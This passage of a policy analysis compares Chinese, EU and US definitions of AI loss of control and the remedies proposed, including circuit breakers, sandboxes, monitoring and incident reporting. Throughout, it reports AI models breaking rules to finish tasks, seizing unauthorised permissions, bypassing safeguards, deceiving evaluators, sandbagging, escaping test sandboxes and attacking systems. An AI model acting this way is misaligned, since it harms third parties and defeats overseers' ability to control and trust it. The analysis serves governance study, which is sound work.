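TC260 also moved the entry on loss of control to a new category. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards expert posted to China, explains that version 2.0 added "derivative" risks to the existing categories of inherent and application risks. The new category covers AI's wider effects on society and the environment, and its other entries include employment, energy use and emotional dependence. The placement is odd because the other entries describe what happens to a society that uses a great deal of AI, while this one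 describes a machine that acts on its own.

Version 2.0 is the first to include remedies explicitly aimed at loss of control. It added a governing principle, which the Straits Times translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. Loss of control is at the top of the appendix's list, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 wants a "human control system" at critical stages so that humans keep the final decision, and it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker usually cuts a system off automatically when a measured value passes a limit, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a steep fall. One-click control presumably lets a person cut the system off by hand.

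These measures do not depend on any theory of why control fails. A working switch will stop a system whether it is self-aware, seeks power or has a software bug, so engineers can install one without first defining self-awareness. They can also build it in advance, so it suits a sudden leap. But the sentence describes a system that copies itself and seeks power, and a switch in one data centre is not enough to stop such a system. The switch would have to trip before the first copy left and sit where the system could not alter it. Otherwise the off-switch arithmetic applies, and the system has a reason to disable the switch.

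Leaving the final decision to a human has a different weakness, which is that it protects against loss of control only if someone can still tell a good decision from a bad one. The same is true of the hospital managers' formal right to overrule their purchasing agent.

Jiang notes that the appendix also asks for value alignment, meaning that AI should pursue what people value. Unlike a circuit breaker, alignment addresses a cause of losing control, but the sentence on loss of control does not mention misaligned goals. It lists only a leap in intelligence, the acquisition of resources, self-replication, self-awareness and the pursuit of power. The drafters seem to have taken remedies from the international discussion of AI safety without revising the scenario to match.

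Version 2.0 also contains more practical advice. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts over 30 measures across the life of a system. For example, a company should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version during development and should keep logs during operation. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. That is fair for most of the risks. On loss of control, version 2.0 names a few safeguards, where version 1.0 had almost nothing.

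Version 1.0 had only the general idea of grading systems, but a new scheme made capability a formal factor in grading. SESEC lists five levels, from low to extremely serious risk, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A very capable model could therefore receive a high grade even in an ordinary setting, which would partly close the gap that left the laboratory model in the earlier example without emergency controls. But a grade given before a leap in capability would be out of date afterward.

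Two Chinese scholars described the change as large. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap" in governance logic, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks, such as AI "evolving uncontrollable behavior", into policy. Wang's praise was to be expected, since his commentary appeared on the internet regulator's own website. Hong's brief description of the danger is more telling because it mentions behaviour but leaves out self-awareness.

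### Rule-breaking in version 3.0

In the preface to version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 wrote that AI "has already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. In recursive self-improvement, an AI helps to build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one. TC260 asked whether the speed and direction of the technology would exceed what humans can foresee and control, and called for vigilance. According to an English summary above Thorbecke's (2026) newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, AI "may show" such a trend. This wording is milder than the Chinese, which treats the trend as a fact and leaves only its consequences open.

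The leap described in 2025 was a possible future event in some AI system, which would then compete with people. Self-acceleration is a different concern because it is already under way, and people might lose control over the direction of the technology as a whole. If each company feared falling behind the others, people could be unable to set the pace of development even with a working off switch for every model, so a circuit breaker on a particular system does not address this concern.

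The other new passage, headed "behaviour departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期), concerns current models. TC260 wrote that a model may break rules to complete a task or achieve a goal. It may take system permissions and external resources without authorisation, bypass safety protections, and even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

TC260 lists this entry among the "inherent" risks of models, beside hallucination and malicious prompts, so it treats the behaviour as a technical defect for engineers to find and repair. The entry keeps one item from the 2024 sentence, the acquisition of "external resources". Version 1.0 described this as something a future AI might do on its way to competing with humans, while version 3.0 describes it as something a model may do to finish its work. The new entry does not mention self-replication, self-awareness or the search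 for power.

This explanation is close to the standard argument that an AI may seek power as a means to another goal. The model breaks a rule because the rule prevents it from completing its task. TC260 makes the point more clearly in an entry on cyberattacks by autonomous agents, which says that an agent pursuing a "legitimate" task goal (正当的任务目标) may break the rules, form an intention to attack on its own and carry out the attack. Since the task is legitimate, the user's request is not the source of the problem.

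The problem may still have started in training, because a user can give a reasonable task to a model that was rewarded in training for finishing and hardly penalised for cheating. TC260 comes close to this explanation in a neighbouring entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, where it writes that insufficient safety alignment during training leaves a model unable to internalise safety rules. Together, the two entries give a fairly complete account, in which training fails to make the model internalise the rules and an ordinary task then gives it a reason to break them. But TC260 lists the entries separately and does not connect them.

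The same entry on safety mechanisms criticises both closed and open release. When a model is closed, the company designs the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit. When a model is open, anyone who downloads it can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Closed models therefore need outside inspection. Open models are a harder problem, because the developer cannot shut down a model running on somebody else's machine.

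For agents, TC260 gives further causes of loss of control that have little to do with a model's aims. Someone may steal the agent's credentials or give it too many permissions. The agent may misunderstand what its user wants, an attacker may hijack its goal, or false information may corrupt its memory. A purchasing agent that follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's web page would be out of control in Tsinghua's first sense, and the obvious remedies are ordinary computer security measures. TC260 also describes how one out-of-control robot can spread disorder through a group of robots that work together, such as those in an automated warehouse.

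Version 3.0 still treats escape from human control as a possible derivative risk. The introduction to its risk list presents this as an extreme case, using the word "even" (甚至), and does not mention self-awareness. It is unconfirmed whether the detailed entry on derivative risks keeps the sentence about self-awareness, and which technical measures or appendix principles, if any, address it. The release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), does not mention self-awareness, nor did the legal scholar Wen Yuheng when explaining the new version to CCTV News, though such short items might well omit one sentence of a long document.

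The remedies have shifted towards agents. In version 3.0, the principle on preventing loss of control lists losing control of agents' behaviour as a prominent risk. It calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control, a phrase that Xi Jinping had also used in July. A new appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents in nine pages of the Chinese text, while technical measures against all the derivative risks together take up about one page. TC260 gave far more space to agents that misbehave in use than to the more distant scenarios.

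TC260 also gave more weight to extreme outcomes in its principles. Version 1.0 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0, the list included risks to human survival and development, and the committee wanted to study common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. The same passage, however, called promoting innovation the first priority and favoured regulatory "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies may make and correct mistakes. TC260 separately referred to technical sandboxes, which isolate a model from the internet.

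How well these measures work will depend a good deal on testing. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. The tests would change with the technology. In the same programme, Wang Zhiwei, from a technical centre of the internet regulator, admitted that China still lacked routine professional testing of safety guardrails. This gap is serious because the framework warns of models that deceive evaluators. If a model can hide its abilities from a company's test, a third party that repeats the test may miss them too.

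### The guidelines on agents of May 2026

Four months before version 3.0, China's internet regulator and other bodies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions an agent makes by itself.

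The qualifier "operational" and the other items on the list suggest that the term refers to a system that stops working properly, but the reported passages don't explain why this would happen. The regulators also expect recovery to be possible, since they ask developers to prepare for it. Under the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an agent that a company could block and restore at reasonable cost would not count as a case of loss of control. The term therefore covers both a fault that engineers are supposed to repair and, in TC260's older sentence, a contest between AI and humanity.

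The guidelines also assign the final decision to the user. In 2025, TC260 had reserved it for "humans", which could mean the developer, the operator or the state. Leaving the decision to the user makes sense when an agent spends the user's money, but it is less reassuring when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer in the middle of a task, because the user may not know there was anything to decide.

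Reuters adds that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American developer Anthropic has advocated. Under Chinese standards, however, developers may commission third-party safety assessments, and outside bodies and security researchers are expected to test open models.

### Breaking rules without consciousness

Chinese experts had to explain such behaviour to the public in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report on AI that oversteps its limits, Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, said that AI has learned unethical ways of solving problems from the many human examples on the internet, and that developers have not done enough to teach it that these methods are unacceptable. He saw the real danger in the means AI chooses to solve a problem, not in any intent to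 hurt people.

Zeng's explanation fills a gap in TC260's by covering where the model got its methods as well as why it used them. It would also suggest a remedy, better value alignment in training. The explanation is plausible as an account of the incident but hard to check. A model could have learned to break into computers from people's descriptions of doing so, or it could have discovered during training that breaking in earned a higher score, and an outside observer would struggle to tell which had happened.

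Hu Naying is a deputy director at the AI institute of CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank. In *AI越界警示*, a commentary Xinhua published on 28 October 2026, she argued that recent incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, let alone conscious. Behaviour that resembles deception does not prove humanlike intention either, though it can do real harm. She pointed out that some of the tests were run without safeguards that the public versions of the models have, so their results do not apply directly to everyday use.

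Hu's own institute, CAICT, had tried to reproduce the reported behaviour and found that some leading models, under particular test conditions, exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. Its researchers also saw models widen the scope of their actions when something blocked their goal. Hu was therefore denying only that the behaviour reveals a conscious mind, not that it occurs.

Her term for consciousness, 自主意识, literally means "autonomous consciousness" and is close but not identical to TC260's 自我意识 ("self-awareness"). She did not mention the committee's sentence. TC260 had written only that self-awareness could not be ruled out in the future, so the lack of evidence for it in 2026 does not contradict the committee. Her commentary does weaken any claim that the incidents prove the 2024 scenario has begun. She was also more cautious than CAICT, which had earlier used AI agents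 conversing in a non-human language to illustrate self-awareness.

Hu identified three ways in which the trouble can start. A person may deliberately provoke it, a model may look for a forbidden route to its goal, or a badly configured environment may leave a door open. She then explained why the trouble gets through, and each of her reasons has a matching remedy:

- Training and evaluation may reward a model for completing tasks without sufficiently restricting how it does so, and the model then exploits loopholes. Hu wants alignment to cover actions over long tasks as well as what a model writes, so that it respects its permissions and stops at the limit.
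- Developers may rely on instructions where they need barriers. A prompt that forbids internet access is no substitute for disconnecting the network. Her remedy is protection that works independently of the model, including network isolation, minimal permissions and human confirmation before an agent touches money, important data or production equipment.
- Monitoring may miss odd behaviour hidden among thousands of normal operations, and a single test before release cannot cover later changes. Hu recommends detecting anomalies during use and repeating the tests after major updates or whenever an agent receives new tools or wider permissions.

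The first reason is goal misspecification, though it isn't called that, because the score leaves out something the developers care about. The second would matter even if the first were solved. A model that had never learned to break rules could still misread an instruction to stay offline, and unplugging the network cable would make that mistake harmless.

Her commentary links cause and remedy more closely than the sentences on control in versions 1.0 and 2.0 do, by leaving out the question of awareness. As an expert's article, it imposes no duties. But she is an official at an institution close to the government, the article appeared in a state newspaper six weeks after version 3.0, and its explanation agrees with TC260's new entry on models that break rules to finish a task.

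### Who writes the frameworks, and for whom

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guides work on the frameworks, and TC260 publishes them. The organisations that do much of the drafting have changed between versions. For version 2.0, the official announcement translated by Geopolitechs credits China's national computer emergency response centre with organising AI institutions, research institutes and companies. For version 3.0, Xinhua names the China Academy of Cyberspace Research and the regulator's own data and technology centre. The number of drafters may help explain why the series contains both a speculative sentence about self-awareness and a matter-of-fact list of stolen credentials.

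None of the versions is binding, so a Chinese company would break no law by ignoring the framework, though its regulator might well ask the company why. The announcement calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of the committee. Wen Yuheng, who likened version 3.0 to a ruler for regulators, also suggests in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that companies will win users' trust by adopting it.

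Observers disagree about the intended audience. Sheehan and Singer think that version 2.0 is aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They note that it was released at a domestic event a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different initiative. Domestic standards work also followed both versions quickly. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the first framework four months after it appeared, and invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading ten days after version 2.0.

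There is evidence that the frameworks are also meant for an international audience, some of it from Sheehan and Singer themselves. TC260 wrote the first version to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme, and published official English translations. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), an English-language article in a state newspaper, presented version 2.0 as a way to promote global consensus. Geopolitechs sees a move from a domestic focus to an international presence, but expects the regulator to concentrate on rules at home while a new World AI Cooperation Organization represents China abroad. TC260 refers to that organisation in the principles of version 3.0 as a platform for cooperation.

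How much the self-awareness sentence shows about Chinese views depends on whether the frameworks are mainly diplomacy or mainly guidance for Chinese officials. If they are mainly diplomacy, the sentence may be a signal that China shares other countries' fears, which is easy to send because it obliges no Chinese company to do anything. If they are mainly guidance, the sentence is better evidence of what the country's experts believe, and it could eventually lead to rules. A single document can serve both purposes, since it can include detailed instructions on logs and version rollback, which are of little use to diplomats, as well as a reference to a struggle between AI and humanity for control, which a Chinese engineer would not know how to act on.

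On balance, Sheehan and Singer have the stronger case, because domestic standards are the most visible result so far. But the standards they described as already in force a month after version 2.0 cover the labelling of AI-generated content. They also observe that the desire to control politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. A risk can therefore appear in three successive frameworks without becoming a priority for enforcement. A binding standard that specified where companies must put a circuit breaker, and who must be able to trip it, would be much stronger evidence that the Chinese government is planning for loss of control than another framework that mentions the risk.

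## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Unlike China's frameworks, the European Union's AI Act is legally binding and enforced with fines. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. Recital 110 gives examples of these risks. In the text on the European Commission's website, one clause lists intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, as risks that international approaches have "so far" identified, which leaves room for others.

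The sentence before that one is more useful to an engineer. In it, legislators wrote that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, can arise at any stage of its life, and depend on factors such as its autonomy, its access to tools and whether someone could remove its guardrails. These factors affect how much damage a misaligned model could do but do not explain how it became misaligned.

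The binding duties are in Article 55, which requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". Companies must therefore look for causes, but the article does not list the possible sources of a loss of control. A code of practice published in July 2025 lists them. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments took part.

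### The definition and its eight sources

In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as the danger that "humans" will lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The word "reliably" sets a high standard, since a model that obeys nine shutdown commands out of ten would not meet it. Because the description refers to "humans" in general, ordinary open release is not a loss of control. A company that publishes a model for download cannot shut down every copy, but whoever runs a copy still can. It is less clear whether people must lose all three abilities or only one. One is probably enough, because a model that nobody can switch off is dangerous even if it still takes instructions.

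The drafters then list eight things from which the risk "may emerge". The table sorts them by the part each would play in a loss of control. The last column shows where each item appears in the drafters' longer, general list of risk sources. That list has separate headings for capabilities, propensities (a model's tendencies) and affordances (a model's setup and surroundings, such as its tools and the level of human oversight).

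| Source in the definition | Part it plays | Heading in the general list |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | Cause | Propensity |
| Self-reasoning | Capability | Capability |
| Self-replication | Capability | Capability |
| Self-improvement | Capability | Capability |
| Autonomously creating or improving AI | Capability | Capability |
| Deception | Behaviour | Capability and propensity |
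| Resistance to goal modification | Behaviour | Propensity |
| Power-seeking behaviour | Behaviour | Propensity |

Of the causes the code of practice lists, only misalignment explains why a model would work against people. The code puts it first but does not distinguish a badly chosen objective from a good one that the model learned badly. It also goes further than recital 110 by adding "values" to "intent". For example, a model that helps a user defraud pensioners is aligned with that user's intent but not with most people's values.

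The four capabilities make a loss of control possible but do not give a model a motive. A model that can copy itself but never does is still under control. The last capability, creating or improving AI, could lead to a loss of control even without a motive. If a company instructs an AI to design its successor and nobody understands the result, people may be unable to direct the new model even though neither model resisted them.

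The behaviours are better understood as warning signs than as causes. Resistance to goal modification is nearly circular as an explanation, because a model that successfully resists modification is one that people cannot modify, but it is useful to test for. Power-seeking could be a cause if a system wanted power for its own sake, but the phrase "power-seeking behaviour" refers to what an observer would see. The glossary likewise describes deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, and one of its examples is a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms.

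The code's list does not include consciousness or self-awareness. The closest item is self-reasoning, which in the general list covers a model's ability to reason about itself and to know whether someone is evaluating it.

Stix and colleagues noted that the definition also does not require the loss to be permanent. Samwald and colleagues list "difficult or impossible to reverse" as one of six "contributing characteristics" of systemic risks, along with how quickly a risk can materialise. These traits help a company recognise a systemic risk, but the drafters separate them from the "essential" ones. A temporary loss of control could therefore count in the EU, although the International AI Safety Report's definition would usually exclude it.

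The first sentence of the definition would cover a hospital that can no longer switch off its AI purchasing agent because the wards depend on it. The eight sources would not help explain that case, since all are properties or actions of the model. Human oversight appears only in the general list, under affordances.

### How misalignment entered the definition

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, gave much less detail about causes. Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft general-purpose AI code of practice*, a law-firm summary, describes loss of control as the risk from powerful, autonomous models that people cannot contain. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code*, from another law firm, uses almost the same wording. In these summaries, the danger comes from a model's power and independence, regardless of its goals. The draft treated automated AI research as a separate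 risk because it might lead models to develop quickly and unpredictably.

The second draft, a month later, renamed the risk "loss of human oversight" and merged automated AI research into it. It gave evading oversight and a tendency to "deceive" as examples of the behaviour involved. It listed misalignment, self-replication and power-seeking only as general sources that applied to every systemic risk. The final text restored the name "loss of control" and moved these items into the definition, which made misalignment a stated source of loss of control in particular.

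Two smaller changes also affect the cause. In the second draft, self-reasoning included a model's ability to modify itself. The final text moves that ability to another entry and adds the ability to recognise an evaluation. The drafters also inserted "harmful" before "resistance to goal modification" in the general list. The qualifier makes sense because a model that resists a hacker's attempt to give it new goals is behaving as its developer wants. The definition of loss of control lacks this qualifier so, read literally, it counts that model's resistance as a source of risk.

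The second draft also explains why the code includes a risk with so little direct evidence. The drafters selected risks partly by whether major international texts recognised them, and cited the interim International Scientific Report as one example. Bengio, who led that report, also chaired one of the code's working groups, so the code does not independently confirm the findings of the scientific assessments.

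### From definition to duties

Companies that sign the code must consider four risks for every covered model: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They cannot decide at the outset that loss of control is too speculative to examine. They must write scenarios of how it might happen, which requires some idea of its cause.

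Next, the company gathers evidence by testing the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances with methods that are at least state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. Testers must try to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose. The drafters consider 20 working days enough for most tests. Independent evaluators from outside the company must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, although a rating as loose as "moderate" is acceptable.

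The company then compares the model with risk tiers that it has defined itself. For loss of control, the tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. The company may also include propensities in the tiers. This is odd, because the definition of loss of control begins with misalignment, which the drafters class as a propensity. If the tiers measure only capability, a model that can carry out a long cyberattack unaided but has never disobeyed an instruction goes into a higher tier than a much weaker model that often tampers with its tests.

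There is a good argument for this rule. A model too weak to escape control cannot do so, whatever its tendencies, and capabilities are easier to measure than tendencies when a model may recognise that it is being tested. But a company could satisfy the rule on tiers without measuring the first source in the definition.

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for flawed tests and for safeguards that a model might get round. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Samwald and colleagues give examples of safeguards:

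- filtering out training data that might produce bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer
- monitoring what goes into and comes out of the model
- training it to refuse certain requests
- giving access to a few vetted users first
- defending the other safeguards against the model itself.

The first and third examples of safeguards could reduce misalignment, but none of the examples concerns the choice of training objective. None is an off switch, although the definition of loss of control mentions the ability to shut a model down. A company might need an off switch because its safeguards must be "appropriate" to the risk, but it would have to determine this itself.

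The code's security rules count AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside spies and disgruntled employees. Signatories must isolate models in sandboxes to make it harder for the models to copy out their own weights. A model is exempt from these rules if anyone can download a more capable one. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead, but it makes less sense for escape, because an escaped model can do damage even if a stronger one exists elsewhere.

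By the time it releases a model, the company must normally send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and say when that reasoning would no longer hold. It also covers any use of the model to develop or oversee other models. The company must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

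The deadline for a company's first report on an incident depends on the harm. The company has two days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights. It has ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report covers what happened and who was harmed, and later ones add an analysis of root causes. No deadline applies to loss of control itself. If a model ignored a shutdown command in a laboratory and harmed nobody, the company might treat this as a "near miss" and revise its risk assessment, but it would not have to report it within days.

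### Is the list too broad?

A test designer could fairly object that the definition gives too little detail. The code explains self-reasoning by example and defines deception, but it leaves most of the other terms open. "Self-improvement" might refer to a model that rewrites its own weights or to an agent that keeps notes on its past mistakes. Two companies could run entirely different tests, set incompatible tiers and both claim to follow the code. The general list of sources is explicitly non-exhaustive, so neither company could be sure that its tests were complete.

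The drafters wrote broadly as a precaution and because AI develops quickly. In the recitals, they invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. They also want companies to interpret the code by its purpose so that it remains "effective, relevant, and future-proof". The European Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, and models can change a lot in that time. If the drafters had listed only the behaviours that researchers had documented by mid-2025, a company could have ignored a new one until the next review.

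This is a good reason to keep the list of sources broad, because an extra item adds little work when a company is writing scenarios, but it is a weaker reason to leave the tiers so open. A tier is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards, and the AI Office will struggle to judge whether a company has set one too high if every company measures something different. The Office could narrow the tests in its guidance, which companies are supposed to read together with the code, without rewriting the definition.

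### Who has to comply

The rules on systemic risk apply to a few companies. The law presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply, and has to demonstrate it by other means. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The European Commission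 maintains that the code creates no new obligations. Kaplan is partly right, because the code sets two-day deadlines and capability tiers that do not appear in Article 55. But Meta avoided only those particular methods by refusing to sign, and the Act still requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to models, require safeguards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice" and formal powers as an option when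 talks are not enough.

Incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models soon made talks look insufficient. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

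The Commission's tone also hardened. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who told reporters on 11 September that providers should "get their advanced models under control" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. A recall takes a model off the market but would not necessarily stop a company from running it internally, and both summer incidents happened during testing.

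OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. By late November the Commission had also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, how they had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These questions are mostly about containment and oversight, and less about misalignment, which is harder to establish from documents.

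It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether it applies to models that escape a testing environment, and lawyers have argued that its research exemption covers testing. The opposing argument is that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale, which recital 110 supports by referring to the model's entire lifecycle. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) had already set out arguments on both sides of a related question, whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. If the exemption covers all testing, the EU could act against an unsafe model only once it was on the market, but a model that escapes from a test can do harm before then.

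The AI Office's capacity is another difficulty. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including companies' test results. This matters particularly for loss of control, because the companies also write the tiers they use to assess their models.

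In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

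## United States laws and bills

American legislators have mostly defined loss of control by describing something a model might do, such as evading its developer, and they usually specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount. Their definitions mostly leave out causes, whereas the EU's code of practice starts with misalignment. Congress has passed no law on the subject, so the laws in force come from the states. The federal government has produced several bills and a few executive documents, and the risk has largely disappeared from the executive documents.

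### The executive branch

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 already described loss of control as a behaviour. It required developers to share safety test results with the government if their models could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its three examples of such dangers were making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The last example names a behaviour and a method but does not explain why a model would evade control. It is also unclear who would evade oversight, since "permitting" could describe a model that helps a criminal avoid it or one that avoids it by itself. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

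The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 concentrates on cyberattacks and weapons in its passage on the dangers of frontier models, and does not list loss of control among them. It does recommend research on AI control and on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output). The administration reasoned that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or in other work where lives are at stake. The same research would help against loss of control, but the plan treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI. Two months later, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported White House warnings that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China.

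The executive branch has still intervened against particular models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The order limited who could use the models but did not address whether the models obey their users. But it influenced the later debate over who should be able to halt a model and how quickly.

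### California's Senate Bill 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes California as the first state with a statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

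In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the opening findings come closest to naming a cause. In them, the legislators express concern that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, unless companies develop it with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". The findings therefore attribute the risk to powerful capabilities combined with careless companies. They do not mention goals a model might have or how training might go wrong.

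The definitions are what bind companies. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
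- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The third item describes loss of control without using the term. It does not require an explanation of why the model escaped control, so a court could apply it to a self-aware machine or to one with a software fault.

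The second item also covers some passive loss of control, since oversight can be missing either because the model escaped it or because the company never assigned anyone to watch. The comparison with human crimes is harder to apply. Theft normally requires intent, so a person who sends money to the wrong account by mistake has not committed theft. If a model does the same, a court would have to imagine a human in its place and decide what that human intended.

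Companies must report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

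The text does not define "loss of control", but the injury requirement severely limits the third item. If a model copied itself to servers outside its laboratory and drained $900 million from bank accounts, the third item would not apply unless someone was hurt. The second item would not apply either, because the damage would be below $1 billion.

Deception is the one kind of incident that the company must report even if nobody is harmed. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is sensible because otherwise every successful test for deception would be an incident. On a plain reading, the exclusion does not cover a model that alters its logs during an ordinary test of coding skill. The company would still have considerable discretion, because it would have to judge whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

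A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is the law's most direct requirement on loss of control. Whether the EU's AI Act also covers internal use is disputed. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use.

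California's AI safety law requires a developer to follow its own framework but sets no minimum standard for the safeguards in it. A developer that promised only to check its logs weekly, and did so, could be complying. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for future regulation.

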